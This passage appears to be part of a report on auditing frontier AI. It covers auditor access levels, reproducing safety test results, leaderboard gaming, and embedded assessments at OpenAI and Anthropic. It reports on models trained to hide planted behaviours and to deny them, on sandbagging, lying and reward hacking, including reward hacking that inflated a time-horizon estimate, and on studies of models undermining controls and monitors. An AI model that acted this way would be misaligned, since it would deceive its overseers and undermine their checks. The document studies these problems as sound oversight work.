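This suggests that access helps, but four teams are too few to settle the question. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, it would be the API-only team a quarter of the time. The winning teams had both weights and data, so the result doesn't show which of the two they needed. The data also contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited, and a hidden objective that arose by accident might not come with such documents. The same people can't repeat the exercise because they now know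 the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided the last problem by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or an unstated preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, it was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied text openings, which the target model then continued without the usual chat format.

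Tools that read or changed the model's internals did worse than that. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. On the models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment with the four teams, because the agent never got the training data, which may be what the winning teams needed most. The agent was also a fairly small model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that often misread what its tools turned up, so a skilled person might do more with the same tools. The best "black-box" tools relied on things that most commercial chat services don't allow, such as making the model continue raw text or write the user's next message. I am therefore wary of concluding from AuditBench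 that the public interface is enough for an audit.

Taylor and colleagues ran another game with human teams in 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough in that game to identify models that were sandbagging.

Goyal and colleagues varied access more finely, along with the number of queries and the size of the auditor's detection program, a small neural network called a probe. They tried three tasks:

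- **Estimating a fairness gap**, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe was large enough. The gap is a fact about outputs, so the outputs already contain the answer.
- **Catching a developer who cheats** by reporting the model's answer to a different input. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. It improved as more of the internals became visible.
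- **Detecting lies** by four open-weight language models. The score here is the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing. With 3,000 transcripts and no internals it scored 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and a single internal layer it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer, 0.98.

Even with full access and all the data, the lie detector's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies it had not been trained on. An auditor looking for an unknown deception faces this harder case. The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, so their figures may not carry over to a large language model, though the reason behind the fairness result probably does.

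### Deep access without handing over the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than query a model. A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter, and a clean result applies only to the inputs tested. A tester with access to the model's internals can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a bad answer, and search in that direction. Retraining the model can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. The tester can also examine the filter and the model separately, which would settle the nerve agent question.

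Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester can only collect conversations in which the model did or didn't pander to a conservative or a liberal. If a tester with white-box access found no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal state, that would be better evidence that the model can't pander in this way, though how much better would depend on how well the tester had looked.

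*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing. It calls such access the necessary minimum, and points out that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice and that the access carries less risk than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum needn't be sufficient, and the main disagreement is with companies that fear theft.

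Auditors can use a model's internals without having a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues propose an interface through which auditors run their own programs on the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could first develop a test on a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one. If the interface is too restrictive, they could work in a secure room at the company under confidentiality agreements, much as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do.

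The difficulty is deciding what the interface may return. Some harmless-looking outputs, such as the weights multiplied by the activations, could be used to reconstruct the weights. Someone therefore has to screen the auditor's requests, and a company that does its own screening can refuse requests it finds awkward. Casper and colleagues want a process for settling such disputes. Practical experience is limited. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system in which protected hardware keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

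### Permission isn't enough

Many people who are allowed to test a model can't afford to do it properly. AuditBench compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models, running each set 16 times on each model, for a total of 11,648 runs. The agent wrote about 25,000 tokens per run, or about 290 million in total. At $5 per million tokens, that costs roughly $1,450, which is more than a $1,000 research grant. This excludes the cost of the tokens the agent read and of running the models under investigation. Anyone working on the largest open-weight models also has to pay for the processors.

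Professional audits cost even more. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months and relying heavily on the company's word would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit that draws on direct evidence over several months might cost $1 million or more, and one with continuous access might cost several million dollars a year. University groups can rarely pay that much, so they can realistically get deep access only to smaller open-weight or fully open models.

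Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain, with a company that won't show the model's internals paying for more queries or computing power instead. That could be a good deal for an auditor checking a fairness claim. It would be a bad one for an auditor who suspects the developer of swapping answers, because extra queries didn't help in the researchers' experiment until the auditor could see more than the model's final prediction.

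## Repeating a test with open tools and public benchmarks

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model and reports that it gave harmful answers to 6 of 200 dangerous requests, or 3%. System cards contain many such figures. An outsider with the right hardware can check this one by rerunning the test.

The outsider first has to settle on one exact version of the model. With an open-weight model, they can download the file that the developer tested and record its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. With a closed model, they have to request a dated version instead of the company's current one. The date of the test matters too, because the company can change the filters around a model without renaming it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) lists protection against unexpected model updates as a safety benefit of open systems.

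The outsider also needs the exact wording of the 200 requests. New requests on the same topics might be easier or harder to refuse, so a different result would be weak evidence against the developer's figure.

### Copying the harness

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide divides a test into three parts. The dataset pairs each prompt with a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading. The solver gets an answer from the model. It may simply send the prompt, or it may be an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer grades the answer by matching text, checking a multiple-choice letter or having a language model judge it.

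Each part has settings that can change the result. In one of the guide's examples, the solver starts with a prompt saying that the model is a computer security expert and should answer in a few words. A refusal test with that prompt may give a different refusal rate from one without it. The example settings for a hacking exercise allow three attempts and 30 messages. When a language model grades the answers, Inspect uses the model under test by default. That is a poor choice for a harm test, because a model that doesn't recognise an answer as dangerous when writing it may also miss the danger when grading it. The tester can choose another grader with one setting, but has to know which grader the developer used to repeat the same test.

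If the developer used a published test, much of this work is already done. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* is a public collection of tests with a category for safeguards, and a tester can run any of them with a single command. The collection had more than 70 tests in mid-2025 (*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository*, 2025) and more than 200 a year later (the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*). Some contributed tests will have faults. In the collection's documentation, *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, Generality Labs asks anyone who finds a fault to open an issue and upload logs that demonstrate it.

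The tester should record the versions of both the model and the harness. The UK AI Security Institute released *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) on 20 May and *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) by 26 September.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains another open tool, a harness that runs language models through many standard tests. Spisak, Greco and colleagues report that hundreds of papers have used it, so a tester can often compare a new score with published ones. The harness can also score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, if the tester has access to them. François and colleagues point out that some closed interfaces don't return the probabilities that certain safety metrics require.

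Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates test conversations. The tester writes a short scenario, such as one in which an office assistant finds evidence of fraud. One language model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the tools, adapting to the target model's responses. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Petri can find problems that a fixed list of prompts would miss. But because the auditor writes a new conversation each time, someone repeating a Petri result needs the same scenarios, auditor and judge, and should compare how often the behaviour appears over many conversations.

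### Six harmful answers or thirteen

The outsider runs the 200 requests and finds 13 harmful answers, or 6.5%, more than twice the developer's rate. This difference does not by itself show that the developer understated the danger.

But both figures come from small numbers of failures. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. That range is about 1.4% to 6.4% for 6 failures in 200, and about 3.8% to 10.8% for 13 in 200. (These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual textbook formula when failures are rare.) Because the developer's 3% is also uncertain, the fact that it lies outside the outsider's interval isn't enough to show that the underlying rates differ.

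A standard test compares the two results directly. Together the two runs produced 19 harmful answers in 400, a pooled rate of 4.75%. If both runs had that underlying rate, the difference between them would have a standard error of

√(0.0475 × 0.9525 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0213,

or 2.13 percentage points. The observed difference is 3.5 points, so z, the difference divided by its standard error, is about 1.6. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96. A gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten even if nothing had changed between the runs.

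With 1,000 prompts each and the same rates, the conclusion changes:

| Prompts in each run | Developer | Outsider | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 (3%; interval 1.4–6.4%) | 13 (6.5%; interval 3.8–10.8%) | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 30 (3%; interval 2.1–4.3%) | 65 (6.5%; interval 5.1–8.2%) | 3.7 |

A z of 3.7 would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 tries. The smaller test had too few prompts to show whether the developer was right. If the true rates were 3% and 6.5%, two runs of 200 prompts would fail to detect the difference more than half the time. To detect it four times out of five, each run would need nearly 600 prompts. Even a perfect score on 200 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 2%.

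Running each of the 200 prompts five times doesn't give the outsider 1,000 independent results. Some prompts will fail nearly every time and others never, so the five answers to one prompt tend to be similar. Repeated trials are still useful because they show how much of the variation comes from randomness in the model's answers. The outsider should average the trials for each prompt, then calculate the uncertainty across the 200 averages.

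The developer's logs would help more. If both runs used the same prompts, the outsider could compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the developer's 6 failures were all among the outsider's 13. Then seven prompts changed from safe to harmful and none changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all seven would go the same way only about 1.6% of the time. If the two sets of failures didn't overlap at all, the same totals would be unremarkable. Outsiders can't make this comparison if the developer publishes only "3%".

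Confirming the developer's 3% figure also doesn't show that the safeguard would stop a determined attacker, who can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 26% of the time. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower, but attackers can also change their wording.

### When the results don't match

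If the larger test still gives 6.5%, something differs between the two runs, possibly a setting that the developer never reported. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the larger budget. A reported failure on such a test means little without the token budget, and the result is at best a lower bound on what the model can do.

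OpenAI recommends that reports state the claim being tested, the model and its safeguards, the tools, the number of attempts, the budget and the checks for invalid results. It makes an exception for security and confidentiality. That is reasonable for details of a working cyberattack, but it could also allow a report to leave out an embarrassing test setting. When METR moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, it reported the change and retested models so that readers wouldn't mistake the effect of the new software for a change in the models.

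The model may also have changed since the original test, or the test may have used a different model from the one people assumed. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did very well on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators, who said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then added the version that people could download. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that this version did significantly worse. Anyone who had tried to reproduce the original score with the public weights would have failed, even if they had made no mistakes.

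The model may also have seen the 200 requests in training. The outsider can check for this by rewording the requests without changing what they ask for. If the model refuses the originals and answers the new versions, it may have learned the test instead of a general rule. The rewording could also have made the requests less obviously dangerous, so it helps to run both versions on other models and see whether they show the same gap. Agents that can browse the web may also find the answers online.

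An automated scorer can fail a correct solution or pass a bad one. OpenAI describes an example of the second error in METR's test of GPT-5.4. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a person would need) that the model is predicted to complete at a given success rate. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. People then reviewed the runs and found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An outsider who copied the harness and trusted the automatic scores would have reproduced the inflated 13-hour estimate.

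When harmful answers are rare, even a fairly accurate scorer can make them look much more common. In the invented example, 194 of the developer's 200 answers were harmless. If a scorer flagged the 6 harmful answers but also wrongly flagged 7 harmless ones, less than 4% of them, it would count 13 harmful answers instead of 6. The outsider should read all 13 flagged answers, and a sample of the others in case the scorer missed something. Ideally, two people would grade them separately without seeing the scorer's results, since people also disagree about whether a vague recipe counts as dangerous help.

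### Public and hidden test items

Public test items let anyone find a badly worded question, correct the scoring or repeat the result. But a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Keeping the items hidden prevents this as long as they don't leak, but outsiders then have to trust that the items are sensible and that whoever holds them treats every model the same.

Spisak and colleagues surveyed members of the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits, about 2024 and received 110 responses. Respondents did not trust existing benchmarks, and their top request was better safety evaluations.

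AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, combines the two approaches. Its first full version, from December 2024, covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation. It has 12,000 practice prompts, a sample of which anyone can download, and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps hidden for the official test. MLCommons uses a group of evaluator models to check whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. It then grades the system on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent", mostly by comparing its rate of violations with that of a reference system built from open models. The top grade requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of answers.

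That threshold would be meaningless on 200 prompts. On 12,000, it allows fewer than 12 violations, which is enough to distinguish an excellent system from one that fails 1% of the time. But if the evaluator models misjudge even a few responses in a thousand, those errors could decide the grade.

An outsider can run the downloadable practice prompts and see whether the result is roughly in line with the published grade. They can't reproduce the grade, because they have neither the hidden prompts nor the official evaluator. Unlike outsiders, MLCommons can compare a system's results on the practice and hidden prompts. If the two sets are equally hard, a system that does much better on the practice prompts has probably been trained on them.

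An organization that keeps its test hidden can reduce how much others have to take on trust. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the items before testing and release the items once it retires them. Anyone could then confirm that the items hadn't changed and judge whether they were any good, though only after people had relied on the results. Even late publication may be too dangerous for questions about nerve agents, so such tests suit a government institute or a contractor better than an open repository.

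### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena tests models on whatever prompts its users type, rather than on a fixed set of items. Two anonymous models answer each prompt, and the user votes for the better answer. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now run by a company called Arena, formerly LMArena.

The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, a model that leads an opponent by *d* points has a 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) chance of beating it. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and an 11-point lead about 51.6%.

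Votes measure what people like, which isn't the same as safety. But UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that Arena has added an alignment category, which covers unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Companies can now cite Arena to support safety claims, so it matters whether they can influence its rankings.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested several versions of a model privately and published only one score. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. They found no private versions from academic labs. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the study grew out of Cohere's experience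 submitting models.

Private testing helps companies because scores are noisy. If a company submits several equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score, it is partly selecting for luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

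The size of the advantage is less clear. The paper reports its simulated gain as roughly 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. It also attributes the difference between the identical model's two scores to ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlap.

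That last reply doesn't answer the criticism, since selecting the best of several noisy scores would inflate a ranking. But LMArena is probably right that noise alone wouldn't produce a 100-point gain. The intervals for the identical models were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With errors of that size, the best of 10 identical models would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22. A 100-point gain from testing 10 versions would require real differences in quality between them, and users also benefit when a company finds and releases its best version. A bias of 17 points could still move a model up several places, at least until new votes corrected it.

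Singh and colleagues also found that the companies with the most models on the site received the most data from it. OpenAI got an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9%, not 8.8%. Most of this difference comes from how "open" is defined, because the smaller figure covers only fully open models. The paper puts those at 8.9%, and adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

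The data is valuable because companies can train on it. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, the 112% relative gain reported in the paper's abstract. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the experiment didn't measure a gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate closely with the leaderboard's. The experiment does show that collecting new prompts every day doesn't entirely prevent companies from training for the test, because new prompts resemble earlier ones.

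The study's third criticism was that 205 of the 243 models had nearly stopped appearing in votes, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. Most of the models that disappeared without notice were open-weight or fully open. A model's score is less reliable if the model is no longer compared with new ones.

LMArena denied having an unstated policy, since it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and said that any provider could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. It still revised its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to state outright that providers could test multiple versions, and from June 2025 it kept a public list of retired models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that in July it strengthened its filter for repetitive prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and improved the weighting that makes votes on rarely shown models count for more.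 The new weighting widened the confidence intervals, so more models tied.

The accurate result of comparing models is often a tie. In February 2026, The Decoder reported in *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that researchers at MIT and IBM had changed which model came first by removing 2 particular votes out of 57,477. They searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost never have this effect. The top two models were effectively tied, and the votes didn't support ranking one above the other.

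Arena's April 2026 rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, go further. When a company releases an anonymously tested model, its score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. Arena has also published its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation on the votes it releases. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on private versions and for permanent publication of every score, but Arena still lets companies test multiple versions and gives them the results privately, so outsiders can't see how many scores a company discarded.

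## Assessment by outside evaluators under contract

An evaluator with a contract might be able to see a company's discarded scores, along with its code, training records and unreleased models. In exchange, the evaluator usually accepts limits on what it may examine and publish. Anyone relying on the evaluator's report therefore has to read the contract's terms as well as the findings.

### What to ask about the contract

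It helps to know who chose the question an outside evaluator was answering. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes work that gives evaluators very different amounts of freedom. Some teams apply their own methods to a risk such as cyberattacks, while others review tests that OpenAI designed and ran. Subject experts may just try the model on tasks from their field and fill in a survey.

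Over several weeks, outside assessors reviewed the results of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss and recommended changes. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. The assessors didn't retrain the model themselves, so they could have missed a mistake that left no trace in the material they received. OpenAI's reason was that few outside groups have the infrastructure for such experiments, which is probably true, but a review still provides weaker evidence than tests run by outside experts.

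Evaluators also need a question specific enough to answer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports OpenAI's view that a safety claim should specify the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. OpenAI calls a structured argument built from such claims a safety case, which is meant to explain why the company adequately manages the risks of an activity such as training a model.

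OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result. That rules out paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the company.

A reader should also find out which models, records and employees the evaluators had access to, for how long, and who decided whether to grant requests for more.

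The last two questions are whether anything was removed and whether the evaluator may say so. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything. They also treated the output of unreleased models and the terms of the contract as confidential, so an evaluator could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to.

Suppose a public summary lists three weaknesses. If the evaluator is free to disclose whether the company removed anything from the summary, and says it removed nothing, readers can conclude that the evaluator found three. Without that freedom, the evaluator could have found three or eight, and readers couldn't tell which.

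### Three weeks at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to try out an embedded assessment. The researchers examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to the broadcaster CNA, they could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. This assessment was separate from the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

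METR and Redwood found weaknesses. OpenAI later told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October, from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected more transparency next time.

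The summary is good evidence that the monitoring system had weaknesses in July, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to let two nonprofits report weaknesses that didn't exist. Readers can't reliably infer from it how many there were or how serious the worst one was, because the redaction right covers those details. It also doesn't establish that the system is safe now, because the researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

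This doesn't make the exercise a failure, since OpenAI may have got everything it needed from the 61 pages. But readers outside the company should not assume that the public learned as much as OpenAI did.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models deceive or undermine the people in charge of them. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour. Anthropic had announced an arrangement with METR a month earlier.

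| Agreement | Work | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July) | One researcher each for three weeks, on monitoring of agents | Internal code and documents, some staff, always with an escort | A broad summary; evaluators could not disclose redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on whether models subvert controls | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff contacts | Two reports; Apollo may explain how redactions affect them |
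| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks without payment, on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | A report with nothing on internal-only models; Transluce may say if restrictions affected its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI (November) | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records and checkpoints from that run; METR sets priorities within it | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
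| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR at Anthropic (October) | Six people, on models, incidents and safety practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Reports without prior approval; METR may describe redactions |

Apollo has far more time than METR and Redwood had in the summer. Six people working full time for four months would put in about 100 weeks of work, compared with six for METR and Redwood. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will examine whether training rewards subversion (such as a model trying to weaken the controls on its successor), whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

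UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, results from training runs with any available reasoning, and the ability to query checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold material for being unfavourable. That promise is worth having, though Apollo will often be unable to check it, because an evaluator who doesn't receive a document can seldom tell the real reason it was withheld.

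The AI newsletter thezvi quotes the rules on what Apollo may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because it dislikes a finding. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects the conclusion and readers' ability to judge it.

Conversations with employees follow a different procedure. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It has to find independent proof, such as a log, or get OpenAI to formally attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not the engineer's claim.

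Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that, from early December, its staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will see raw reasoning, safety case documents and many transcripts, and can run some of their own tests. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It provides computing power, devices and desks, but Transluce and its staff take no payment.

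Transluce has editorial control over its report and will publish what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. If the two disagree about redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both are part of the organisation under assessment, so no outsider settles the dispute, although Transluce calls the committee independent and it may well be tougher than the executives. The committee also gets the complete, unredacted findings.

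The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in that model but catch it in the released ones, its public report can include only the reassuring result about the released models. Companies use their newest models internally first, and may keep a model internal because it worries them. Reporting that "the tests missed deception in an internal model" would reveal very little about the unreleased product, whose capabilities OpenAI can reasonably want to hide.

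In a footnote quoted by thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. METR will examine a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning (training by reward), for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, which is better than only repeating OpenAI's tests. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader review of OpenAI's monitoring, if they can settle its scope.

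Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. This may well make the models safer, but helping to debug a training run is a different job from judging it for the public. Whether Goodfire provides a fourth independent opinion on OpenAI's safety claims depends on what it publishes.

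### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had just made a similar commitment.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began on 15 October. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six people from METR received company laptops, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details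 of model architecture. METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Only METR has these terms. UA.News describes three tiers of evaluator. The middle tier gets less information than METR but can also publish without approval. The lowest tier, which includes SecureBio (a nonprofit working on biological risks), carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. A statement that Anthropic worked with outside evaluators could therefore refer to any of these three arrangements.

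OpenAI's November agreements don't match either Anthropic's top tier or Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees at all. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is likely to discourage the employees with the most awkward things to report.

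The gap was visible before November. Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published a document on outside assessments. Constantin reports that it envisaged only grey-box access for testing safeguards and let companies request redactions. It also gave companies time to fix problems before publication. That delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense when, for example, the finding is that the company broke one of its own rules.

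That document included the question of whether teams had followed the conditions in a safety case. thezvi points out that none of the four November assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Testing a model can't reveal that, so leaving it out seems worse than leaving out Slack.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. This is a fair criticism of the assessments' scope, but extending it to their conclusions would go too far, since Transluce controls its own text and Apollo has a right to publish unfavourable conclusions. Assessors with different tasks also need somewhat different access.

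Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed say the company is retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In Boise State Public Radio's report, he calls the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to drop quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's public commitment, and thezvi quotes him as saying nobody had a good answer.

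All three have reason to resent the company, but Korbak and Balesni were in a position to see how it dealt with evaluators. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly fired them for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not that accusation was accurate, employees who know about it may hesitate to speak frankly to an assessor, even with permission.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the claims that matter most.

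The company says it must balance access against security and confidentiality, and part of its case for restrictions is strong. METR has agreed to work inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is reasonable to worry that evaluators might carry secrets to a rival. OpenAI's protocols address this risk partly through conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A detailed list of holes in a monitoring system would also help anyone trying to evade it. Whether to give evaluators access to Slack is a harder question than the critics allow, because Slack mixes safety discussions with the rest of the company's business.

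But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also cites malicious actors and commercial secrets, and draws the opposite conclusion, that outsiders should see the material the company can't publish and share their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic faces much the same competitors and thieves as OpenAI, so its decision to accept the risk suggests that security alone doesn't explain OpenAI's narrower terms. However, Anthropic took that risk with only one organisation, and granting a right to publish is easier than honouring it when the findings are bad.

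In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. It also reported that researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. This is a secondhand account in a small outlet. Apollo's own reports will be much better evidence, because Apollo has the right to explain in them which questions it couldn't assess.

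### AEF-1 and the assurance levels

OpenAI is right that evaluators and companies haven't settled on standards for embedded work. There are at least two attempts at a common yardstick.

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. It proposes that outside evaluators should have, at a minimum, enough independence, enough access, and enough freedom to tell the public how they worked. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the operating conditions of its pilot.

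Transluce's terms look mixed on all three counts. It takes no money and controls its text, but OpenAI approves its staff. It sees only the raw reasoning and internal tests that OpenAI selects or agrees to add. It can publish the terms and any refusals, but not what it learns about internal-only models. Documenting these conditions under a standard doesn't remove the restrictions, but it lets readers compare two assessments without guessing what each contract said.

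*Frontier AI Auditing* grades the confidence that an audit can justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

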